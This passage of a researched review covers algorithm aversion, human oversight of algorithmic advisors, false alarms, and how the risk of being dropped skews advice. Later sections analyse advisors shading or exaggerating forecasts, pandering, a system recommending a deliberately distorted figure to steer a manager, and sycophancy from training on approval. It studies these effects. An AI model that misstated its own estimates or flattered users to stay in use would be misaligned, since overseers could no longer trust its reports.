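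Some evidence, however, suggests that people can sometimes sense when an answer is bad. In *But it sounded confident*, users rated their trust in inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot about two points lower than their trust in accurate advice. But this result concerns trust rather than whether users followed the advice, and participants in Experiment 2 above also rated the worse advisor lower while following it just as often.

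*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 exchanges from everyday chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim, and found that users asked for support or disputed the claim in 28.7% of them. About 32% of the chatbots' responses invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In the 71% of exchanges without a challenge, many of the answers were presumably right and users may have checked elsewhere, so these were not all missed errors. The data also exclude answers that got no reply. If a user closed the window after too many bad answers, the data would not show that the user had rejected the last one, so such records are poorly suited to studying abandonment.

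### Which tasks reveal errors

How soon users learn of an error depends mostly on the task. Some of the examples below come from Jones and colleagues and from Lu and Yin.

| Task | What the user finds out |
|---|---|
| Writing a short program or drawing a diagram | Obvious failures show at once, though a program can run and still contain a hidden fault |
| Forecasting next week's sales | The result arrives within days |
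| Long-term investment, diet or career advice | The result takes months or years, and much else will have affected it |
| Applying for a job | The result may come quickly, but a rejection has many possible causes |
| Choosing which students to admit | Only the admitted students' results become known |
| Historical, political or personal questions | There may never be a clear answer |

People should therefore be most likely to abandon an advisor after a streak of errors on tasks like the first two. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants saw every failure and bid less to use the tool. On slower tasks, users may learn of errors in a different order than the advisor made them. Ten investment tips given over a year could all fail in the same market crash, and an investor would see ten failures at once with a single cause.

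Uneven feedback can also lead people to keep an advisor for the wrong jobs. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of someone's programming requests and 30% of her history questions. She notices every programming error, because the program fails, but only one history error in ten. It will seem to her to be wrong 10% of the time on programming and 3% on history, so she may stop using it for programming, the task it does better.

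## Professionals who supervise algorithms at work

People who supervise an algorithm at work differ from most of the participants described so far. They know the subject, often have information the algorithm lacks, and may have to answer for the result. They do resist algorithms, sometimes with worse results, but in the field studies below they mostly resist individual recommendations that conflict with their own judgment. None of these studies shows professionals dropping an accurate system because of a run of errors.

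### Recommendations that conflict with experience

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied a large Asian ridesharing platform that had begun to recommend where drivers should go next. They combined data on individual trips and recommendations with surveys of drivers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it didn't match their own past experience of that place at that time, or if other drivers were doing something different. Good results with the algorithm made drivers more willing to use it.

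A recommendation can conflict with experience without being wrong. A driver who has often waited an hour at the railway station on Tuesday evenings may refuse to go there before she has seen the algorithm make a mistake. If she is relying on only two or three bad evenings, this is another example of the hot stove effect. But her refusal may also be sensible. The platform designed the algorithm to make the whole system more efficient, which could mean sending some drivers to districts where they earn less. Ignoring it could then raise her earnings while making the system less efficient.

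Staff at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, were more likely to overrule an algorithm they understood than one they didn't. Their job was to decide how many of each product to send to each shop. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there and then interviewed 14 employees for *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, employees received recommendations from a simple model for half of their decisions and from a machine learning model for the other half. The simple model used a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, while the machine learning model used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

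When the simple model recommended something surprising, staff came up with stories about how it had reached that number and then overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, because the staff understood the process less well than they believed. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

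The experiment does not show that hiding an algorithm's workings is enough to make people accept it, because staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model. DeStefano and colleagues think that both factors mattered. Like the drivers, staff overruled the model because they disagreed with a recommendation, before they could know whether it was a mistake.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

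Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight radiologists give to an AI's predictions compared with their own reading. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each condition, but the researchers did not vary its calibration. They scored everyone against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

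The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists underweighted the AI. On a scale where 1 means counting evidence at full strength, radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by four. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, she should move to 50%. With the estimated weights, she would move only to about 30%.

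The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist suspects fluid in the lung because of a shadow, and the AI reports a raised probability because of the same shadow, she should not count the shadow twice. This explains why the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent but did harm when it was uncertain. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

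Neither mistake looks like a reaction to visible errors. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention giving feedback after each case, and only 16% of participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Professionals seem to give AI advice too little weight from the start, much as lay people do. Kovach and colleagues compared the radiologists with the participants in their own age-guessing experiment and found the same neglect of the AI in both groups.

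### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

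In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. The researchers classed 44.4% of the cadets' responses and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

These figures measure rejection of advice in general, not reactions to earlier errors. The source and correctness of the advice varied at random from round to round, so no advisor built up a track record. Kahn and colleagues describe feedback only for the practice rounds and did not compare what people did after bad advice with what they did after good advice. They also acknowledge that someone may keep their own answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

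The 45% probably also includes many people who agreed with the AI. The paper reports counting only cases where the AI contradicted the first answer. Because the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds with AI advice, or roughly 260 of the cadets' easier rounds. The paper counts 516, close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received advice. A cadet who correctly identified the aircraft, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, around 200 of their 229 supposed rejections were cases where they agreed with the AI.

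The finding about wrong advice is more solid. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Military training might explain the gap, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were not yet officers, and they earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey regardless of how well they did, so the study provides little evidence about accountability.

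### False alarms, misses and rare events

Many workplace AI systems flag the few cases that need attention, such as a scan that may show a blood clot. The closest older research concerns alarms in cockpits, cars and control rooms. An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to go off when something is, which is a *miss*.

When an event is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a review that pooled studies of AI systems that look for clots in the lungs. The systems caught 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. About 10% of scans in the hospitals covered by the paper showed a clot. In 1,000 such scans, a system with the pooled accuracy would flag 88 of the 100 with clots and 126 of the 900 without, so 59% of its alarms would be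 false. Its negative results would be much more reliable, because only 12 of the 786 scans it cleared, or 1.5%, would contain a clot.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

The share of flagged cases that are real events equals (event rate × share of events caught) ÷ (event rate × share of events caught + (1 − event rate) × share of non-events flagged).

A better detector, one that catches 99% of events and wrongly flags only 1% of other cases, would do as follows in 100,000 cases:

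| Cases with the event | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 8% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 91% | 1 |

In the last row, the chance that any ten consecutive alarms are all false is about 39%, although the detector is right in 99% of cases. An overseer who saw such a run would have little reason to think the detector had broken, and not necessarily any reason to ignore the next alarm. If missing an event is 50 times as bad as checking a false alarm, she should check any alarm with more than about a 2% chance of being real. Designers reason in the same way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they usually set alarms in safety-related workplaces to go off at the slightest deviation, so that few critical events go unnoticed.

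Operators may stop responding to a system that raises too many false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) separates this *cry-wolf effect* from the effect of misses. False alarms should make people respond less when the alarm sounds, while misses should make them trust its silence less and keep checking for themselves. The distinction matters for an AI that flags problems, because a developer who reduces false alarms by making the system less sensitive will cause more misses.

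Experiments have produced mixed results on the cry-wolf effect. Some found that frequent false alarms made people slower or less likely to respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports experiments in which people watched road scenes for hazards with the help of warning sounds. When the warnings' errors included false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether they were mostly reliable or not. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which people responded to warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms, and one in which an unreliable alarm helped because drivers who ignored it were less affected by its misses.

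People can also follow a faulty detector too closely. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants used an aid that marked suspicious areas to search images for signs of cancer. Wrong marks led them to report more cancers that weren't there, the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would produce.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% were false, but where false warnings were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They often acted before the warning came, presumably because they were watching the same aircraft on their screens. Supervisors who rely on alarms to know where to look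 might react differently.

Air traffic controllers' behaviour also shows why a lack of response is a poor measure of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Controllers have no need to respond if they have already turned one of the aircraft or the warning disappears.

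A high rate of false alarms can have causes other than the rarity of the event. Experts who reviewed 315 conflict warnings from an air traffic system in West Africa judged 313 of them false, and *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) attributes these partly to technical causes. Controllers there would have good reason to expect the next warning to be false, and the remedy would be to repair the system.

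The best evidence on how professionals respond to an AI's alarms over several years comes from a hospital study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites adopted an AI tool that put an orange alert on scans with a suspected clot. Radiologists rejected about 30% of these alerts in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. As a group, they came to accept a larger share of the alerts, even though they had judged some to be false from the beginning.

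Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot say whether this was an improvement. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Hospitals may also have encouraged staff to agree with the AI to avoid liability for missed clots, in which case accountability made overseers more willing to follow the system.

Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it cleared. Nine scans in ten have no clot, so a reasonable overseer should expect the tool to be right more often when it clears a scan than when it flags one. The gap is therefore not in itself evidence of a bias against alarms. The 84% agreement also suggests that this tool gave far fewer false alarms than the systems in the published studies. However, radiologists could see its alerts when they made their diagnoses,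 so their agreement is not an independent check.

The 5% of radiologists with the highest rejection rates rejected at least 65% of alerts at first, at least 30% in the second year and at least 50% by the fifth. These were not necessarily the same people each year, and some radiologists read so few scans that one or two rejections could produce an extreme rate. The later rise could be a delayed reaction to errors, but the study does not link a radiologist's rejections to mistakes she had seen the AI make.

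### When an override is justified

An override is justified if it improves the result on average, given what the overseer knows at the time. This is most likely when the overseer has *private information*, relevant facts that the algorithm does not use. The radiologists had the patient's history. The grocery manager might know that the council will close the street outside one shop next week. If her system has never had data on road closures, she should order less for that shop than it recommends, however good its record is.

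A single result is weak evidence of whether an override was justified. Studies in medicine also face the *selective labels* problem. Doctors order more tests for patients they think are ill, so researchers learn the truth mainly about those patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined repeat scans done within 30 days, but only 3.8% of patients had one. Among patients whose first alert the radiologist had rejected, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 65% of the repeat scans showed no clot and 31% showed one. These results can't show how often the radiologists were right to reject the alerts, because the percentages imply only about 26 such patients and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

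A firmer way to tell the two kinds of override apart is to choose at random who may use their judgment and compare the results. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of research in the journal *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the company's inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Their judgment helped most with products that had high profit margins or little sales history. Kesavan and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor guide to profit. A company can therefore earn more by letting people change an algorithm's output, even when the algorithm is the better advisor by the usual measure.

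Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency also seem to have known something useful about assigning cases. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave the agency's analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. Analysts finished a smaller share of their cases on time with the algorithm's lists, by 5 percentage points. The result concerns speed, not quality, but a researcher who assumed that the algorithm was better would have mistaken the managers' judgment for algorithm aversion.

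Professionals can also have good information and use it badly. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, summarised in the same introduction, people forecast demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information it lacked. They tended to settle on a fixed compromise between their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not their information was valuable in that case. Suppose the grocery system recommends 400 lettuces and the manager always goes halfway towards her own figure. If she knows about the road closure and expects to sell 200, she will follow the system too closely, ordering 300 and throwing 100 away. In an ordinary week, when she has only a hunch that the shop will sell 500, she will follow it too little, ordering 450 and probably wasting some of those too.

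Measuring only her average weight of advice, which is 0.5 in both weeks, would miss both mistakes. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, since it helped them see when they had information the algorithm lacked. At Tapestry, by contrast, staff tried to work out how the model had reached its answer. Knowing that her system has no data on road closures is enough for a manager to see that she should override it this week and that three recent misses at other shops are irrelevant.

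## How the risk of being dropped changes an advisor's incentives

If the grocery manager drops her system, its supplier loses a customer, so the supplier has a reason to care about which errors she will tolerate as well as how accurate the forecasts are. Depending on how overseers punish errors, this pressure may favour *low-variance advice*, whose errors stay close to their average size, with few large misses and few near-perfect hits.

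### Two advisors with the same average error

Suppose the shops will sell either 90 or 110 crates of strawberries next week, depending on the weather, and the two figures are equally likely. Advisor A forecasts 100 and is always off by 10. Advisor B picks one of the two figures and is off by 0 or 20 with equal chance. They have the same information and the same average error, but the manager may still prefer one to the other:

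| How the manager reacts to errors | Advisor A | Advisor B | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error | 100 | 200 | A |
| Dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the error | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error | 3.16 | 2.24 | B |
| She drops any advisor that misses by more than 15 | Never dropped | Lasts two forecasts on average | A |
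| She drops any advisor that misses by more than 5 | Dropped after one forecast | Lasts two forecasts on average | B |

Under the square rule, A scores 10², or 100, and B scores 200, the average of 0 and 400. Under the square-root rule, A scores √10, or 3.16, and B scores 2.24, the average of 0 and 4.47. An advisor benefits from low variance when each extra crate of error annoys the manager more than the one before, and from high variance when each extra crate annoys her less.

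Either reaction can lead her to choose a less accurate advisor. Under the square rule, she would prefer an advisor that was off by 14 every week to B, although its average error is 40% larger than B's. Under the square-root rule, she would prefer an advisor that was off by 0 or 39 with equal chance to A, although its average error is nearly twice A's. The first preference could be sensible, because a shop that runs very short may lose customers for good. The second is harder to defend, because few businesses lose less from the twentieth missing crate than from the first.

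The supplier's incentive can also change after a run of errors. Suppose the manager will drop the system if its errors over five weeks total more than 60 crates. If they total 45 after four weeks, the supplier is certain to keep the contract by forecasting like A but risks losing it by forecasting like B. If they total 55, the supplier is certain to lose the contract by forecasting like A but has an even chance of keeping it by forecasting like B. A supplier that has had bad luck may therefore gain from making bolder forecasts when the manager most needs reliable ones.

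### The errors that put people off

Experiments suggest that people's reactions to error are closer to the square-root rule than to the square rule. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found *diminishing sensitivity* to error: each further unit of error mattered less than the one before. All else equal, participants preferred methods whose performance varied more. They chose between methods based on how likely they thought each was to give a near-perfect answer.

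Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes some of the experiments. Participants saw a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that was off by 2 than between forecasts that were off by 10 and by 12. In one experiment, people could pay to upgrade to another forecasting model. They offered more for a model with a better chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings.

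This is evidence that users don't reward low variance. A supplier trying to attract people like these participants would forecast 90 or 110 crates rather than 100.

The same preference makes people less likely to choose good algorithms when the outcome is hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, and participants became more likely to choose themselves. According to Chicago Booth, they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

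No group in the 2015 experiments held that belief. Every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, yet many participants still bet on the human. A preference for near-perfect answers therefore cannot explain every refusal to use an algorithm. That preference also concerns which method people choose, and they may react differently to a bad miss once they have chosen. In the studies described earlier, people relied less on advisors after large early errors and blatant mistakes, and a bold advisor will probably make more of both. It might win more users than a cautious advisor and then lose them faster.

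People also seem to apply something like the cut-off rules in the table. In another of Dietvorst's studies, described in a second Chicago Booth article, participants who believed that an algorithm would forecast better than they could still stuck with human forecasts when they learned that it did not usually meet their performance goal. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. A always meets a target of at most 15 crates of error but never meets a target of at most 5, while B meets either target half the time. Lenient targets therefore favour cautious advice, and the demanding ones that Dietvorst describes favour bold advice.

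### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

An overseer may also use an advisor's forecasts to judge how well informed the advisor is. Economists have studied how this affects human experts, whose pay and careers depend on such judgments. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This can be rational for the manager even though it wastes information useful to everyone else.

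Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required good managers to make similar mistakes, so that a manager who was wrong along with everyone else could still look good. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding does not generally need this assumption. In a simple version of the model, an expert reports private information honestly only if the shared opinion is not too strong compared with the accuracy of that information.

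For example, suppose everyone thinks there is an 80% chance that demand will rise next week. A consultant has private data that point the right way 70% of the time, and this week they point to a fall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a rise is now

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

A rise is still more likely than a fall, with a 63% chance, so a consultant who wants to look well informed will predict a rise. The consultant would have made the same prediction if the data had pointed to a rise, when the chance would have been 90%. The manager therefore learns nothing from the prediction, although she might well order differently at 63% than at 90%. With data of this accuracy, the consultant will report the data honestly only if the shared opinion puts the chance of a rise between 30% and 70%.

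*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested this kind of model in a laboratory. As the model predicts, people who wanted to seem well informed told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, though some of their behaviour did not fit the model.

A consultant who gives numerical forecasts can also report a figure that differs from their honest estimate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a forecaster who combines a shared expectation with some private information. Suppose everyone expects sales of 100 crates, the consultant's private data alone suggest 140, and the two sources are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then 120, halfway between them.

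If the manager assumes that forecast is honest, she can work out that the private data indicated sales of 140. But the consultant expects sales of about 120, which would make those data look inaccurate. The consultant would look better informed if the manager believed the data had indicated 120. An honest forecaster with such data would have predicted 110, so the consultant predicts 110, giving the private data a weight of only a quarter.

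A manager who knows about this incentive will no longer take the forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the consultant then cannot credibly pass on everything the data contain, and that the forecasts become vague instead of biased. The consultant might, for example, say only "high" or "low".

The size of the loss depends on how much the manager already knew. Suppose that both the shared expectation and the private data have a typical error (standard deviation) of 40 crates. The formulas in the 2006 paper then give these results:

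| What the consultant does | Forecast when the private data say 140 | Typical error over many weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the shared expectation | 100 | 40 |
| Reports honestly | 120 | 28 |
| Shades, and the manager takes the forecast at face value | 110 | 32 |
| Says only "high" or "low", and the manager understands | About 123 ("high") | 33 |
| Exaggerates to win a contest, and the manager takes the forecast at face value | About 125 | 29 |

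A's cautious forecast of 100 avoids large misses, but a consultant who shades forecasts toward what others expect makes larger misses in unusual weeks, when good advice is worth most. Shaded forecasts look safe only because nearly everyone else will have missed in the same direction.

The consultant has an incentive to shade forecasts because the manager tries to work out how good the private data were. Punishing errors does not in itself create this incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the manager commits in advance to judging forecasts by the size of their errors, honesty is the consultant's best policy. Outcomes in their model follow a bell curve, so the honest forecast minimises dissatisfaction under the square, square-root and cut-off rules alike. The strawberry example gives different answers under different rules because sales there can take only two values. Ottaviani and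 Sørensen call it a paradox that analysts forecast worse because they want to look good at forecasting.

### Standing out from the crowd

Other rewards push forecasters away from the shared view. *The Wall Street Journal* has run a forecasting contest twice a year and written about the winner. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, moving away from the shared expectation makes a forecaster a little less likely to be right but leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with. When the shared expectation and the private data are equally reliable, forecasters give their private data a weight of (√5 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.62, instead of 0.5, and the forecast in the example rises from 120 to about 125.

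Forecasters who know they are good also have a reason to exaggerate. Better information justifies larger departures from the consensus, so a bold forecast can signal talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study by Lamont in which older forecasters, who may have learned how good they are, strayed further from the consensus.

On balance, the evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen review fits exaggeration better than shading toward the consensus. Two studies of professional forecasts found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, whereas shading would produce the opposite. Real forecasters may face several of these pressures at once, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in one model.

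The supplier of an AI system has a business to protect, even though the system itself has no career. A supplier with one nervous customer might tune its forecasts to stay near last year's sales so that no miss looks foolish, while one competing for first place in a published ranking might tune them to depart further from last year's sales.

### Yes men and advice that the overseer can reject

An overseer can eventually check a consultant's forecasts against what happened. When she can't check advice this way, she can only compare it with what she already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their boss's opinion when the boss evaluates them subjectively.

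Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a boss who has a rough estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work hard on a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who doesn't know that estimate does best by studying the problem, because an accurate answer will tend to be close to it, but one who can find out the boss's estimate does best by repeating it.

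Users who cannot see an advisor's errors judge it partly by whether its advice agrees with their own views, as Lu and Yin's experiment showed, so a developer who wants to keep those users gains by making the advice more agreeable. This pressure should be weak for forecasts of next week's strawberry sales, which users can soon check, and strong for career advice or history, where feedback comes late or never. Training an AI system on users' approval can create the same pressure even if nobody intends it.

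*Why Yes Men* also points out a weakness in the theory. A boss who understood the problem would hide her opinion until the employee had answered, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. It attributes this to their own bosses, who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm what she already believes makes her opinion equally clear, though perhaps only out of habit.

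Yes men are not inevitable, either. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up performance pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Such a contract is easier to imagine between a firm and an employee than between millions of users and a chatbot.

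*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) contains the model closest to the threat of abandonment. An advisor knows more than the overseer about several projects and shares her preferences, except that the advisor gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them all. When that alternative is moderately good for her, the advisor recommends projects that will look better to her, even if another project would be better for both the advisor and the overseer. The effect is probably limited to moderately good alternatives because an overseer with a poor alternative would accept most advice anyway, and one with an excellent alternative would accept none.

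In this model, the advisor panders because the overseer might reject its recommendation, even if she has never seen an error. For example, the grocery system's supplier might know that a small local farm would be the best source of strawberries but recommend a famous brand, because the manager would doubt the farm and might go back to her old methods.

### Why a 20% chance of rain meant 5%

Weather forecasting provides a real example of advice biased in one direction, with unusually good records to check it against. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the rain that fell at 42 places over 14 months. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. It rained on about 270 of those occasions (5.5%), compared with the roughly 986 expected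 if the forecasts had been calibrated.

The bias was mostly in the small probabilities. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. From April to September, when the problem was worst, the average same-day forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

The popular explanation is that the company was protecting itself from angry viewers. People blame the forecaster if rain ruins a picnic after a dry forecast, but count themselves lucky if the sun shines after a wet one. Their reaction depends on the direction of the error as well as its size, so neither A nor B describes the advice that people reward. A forecaster can cause fewer unpleasant surprises by overstating every small chance of rain.

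Much of the evidence for this motive goes back to the writer Nate Silver. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces part of an article in which Silver quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel. Rose said that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble." A passage from Silver's book, which a reader posted on Econlib (2014), says that the bias was deliberate and that the company was willing to admit it. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also calls the bias deliberate, but this is not independent support, because ForecastWatch is Eric Floehr's firm and Floehr supplied Silver with data.

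Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, the way the company's forecasts were edited. Forecasters changed a verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would match the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. Bickel and Kim worked closely with Rose to understand the process, so both explanations rely partly on him.

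The two explanations are compatible. A software fault may have created the bias, and the company may have had little reason to fix it because viewers rarely complain when rain is forecast and the day turns out sunny. Developers who aren't trying to please users can also leave a bias like this in place if they correct only the errors that users report.

Bickel and Kim found that the Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, which is harder to attribute to tact. Eight days ahead, the company forecast a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Silver writes that commercial forecasters avoid saying 50% because it sounds indecisive, but the company's staff rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so this gap came mainly from the computer models.

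ForecastWatch found that the government's National Weather Service gave forecasts closer to the actual frequency of rain than the commercial forecaster's, which fits a commercial motive. But the two organisations also differed in their tools and methods. Nobody in these accounts measured whether viewers switched channels after an unexpected shower, which would be the most direct evidence that the fear of losing them was justified.

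The bias may have changed since then. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that in the southeastern United States from 2008 to 2010, it rained 17% of the times the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance. That figure covers forecasts up to nine days ahead in one region, so we can't tell from it whether the same-day bias had shrunk.

### Recommendations for people who follow only some of them

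Adjusting advice to the overseer's likely reaction can also benefit her. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) studied what an algorithm should recommend to an overseer who follows each recommendation with a certain probability, the *adherence level*, and otherwise does what she did before. Low adherence is common. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

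Partial adherence is most dangerous when one recommendation depends on the next. Suppose the grocery manager orders one large delivery of fish a week and makes £100 on it. The system recommends a small delivery on Monday and another on Thursday, which would make £110. If she orders the small Monday delivery but forgets the Thursday one because she is used to ordering once a week, the shop runs out of fish and she makes only £60.

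If she follows each recommendation with a probability of 70%, the better plan leaves her worse off. She has a 30% chance of ordering the large delivery as usual and making £100. Otherwise she makes £110 or £60, for an average of 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 60, or £95. Her overall average is then £96.50, compared with the £100 she makes now. The system should recommend the new plan only if she would follow more than 80% of its recommendations. Below that, it should advise her to carry on as before, even though she would make more by following the new plan in full.

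In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's starker example, the ideal policy is 10% better than current practice if the overseer always follows it, but worse unless she follows it more than 95% of the time. If she follows it half the time, she does 45% worse than she would without the algorithm's advice. They prove that for any level of adherence short of perfect, there are problems in which the loss is arbitrarily large.

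The best recommendation is often the same whether the overseer departs from the advice at random or, in the worst case, exactly where doing so hurts most. If the algorithm accounts for how often she follows its advice, following it more often never makes her worse off. When both the algorithm and current practice have flaws, following the advice only part of the time can work better than relying entirely on either one.

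An advisor who shades a forecast to protect their reputation makes the overseer less accurate for their own benefit. An adherence-aware algorithm tries to improve the overseer's results, taking as given her habits of following or overruling advice. Sometimes the same change can both make advice more acceptable and improve results. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, where Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders on which workers were likely to overrule the algorithm. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. If only overruling had fallen, the change might have made the advice more acceptable without making it more useful.

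The model assumes that the designer can estimate adherence in advance. It does not describe an overseer who follows the system for two years and gives up after three misses. A supplier that feared this would have to weigh the value of each recommendation against its effect on her willingness to follow later ones. Leaving out a plan that is slightly better on average but likely to fail conspicuously could then help her, if she would otherwise drop a system that is much better than her own judgment.

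An advisor that adjusts for partial adherence may also need to exaggerate. In the earlier lettuce example, the manager always ordered halfway between her own figure and the system's, so she ordered 450 when she expected to sell 500 and the system recommended 400. If the system's actual forecast is 400, it can get her to order that many by recommending 300. This works only while she keeps splitting the difference. In a week when she trusts the system completely, she will order 300 and run out. If she checks its record, she will find forecasts that were 100 lettuces too low and have a good reason to stop using it.

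## What training on user approval does to advice

Training a chatbot on people's ratings makes whatever people approve of more common in its answers. This can skew its advice by accident, whereas a supplier that skews its forecasts to keep a nervous customer does so deliberately. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The training can also favour confident and typical answers.

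### From ratings to rewards

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions, has it write two answers to the same prompt, and asks a human rater which is better. The developer then trains a reward model on many such choices to predict which answers raters will prefer.

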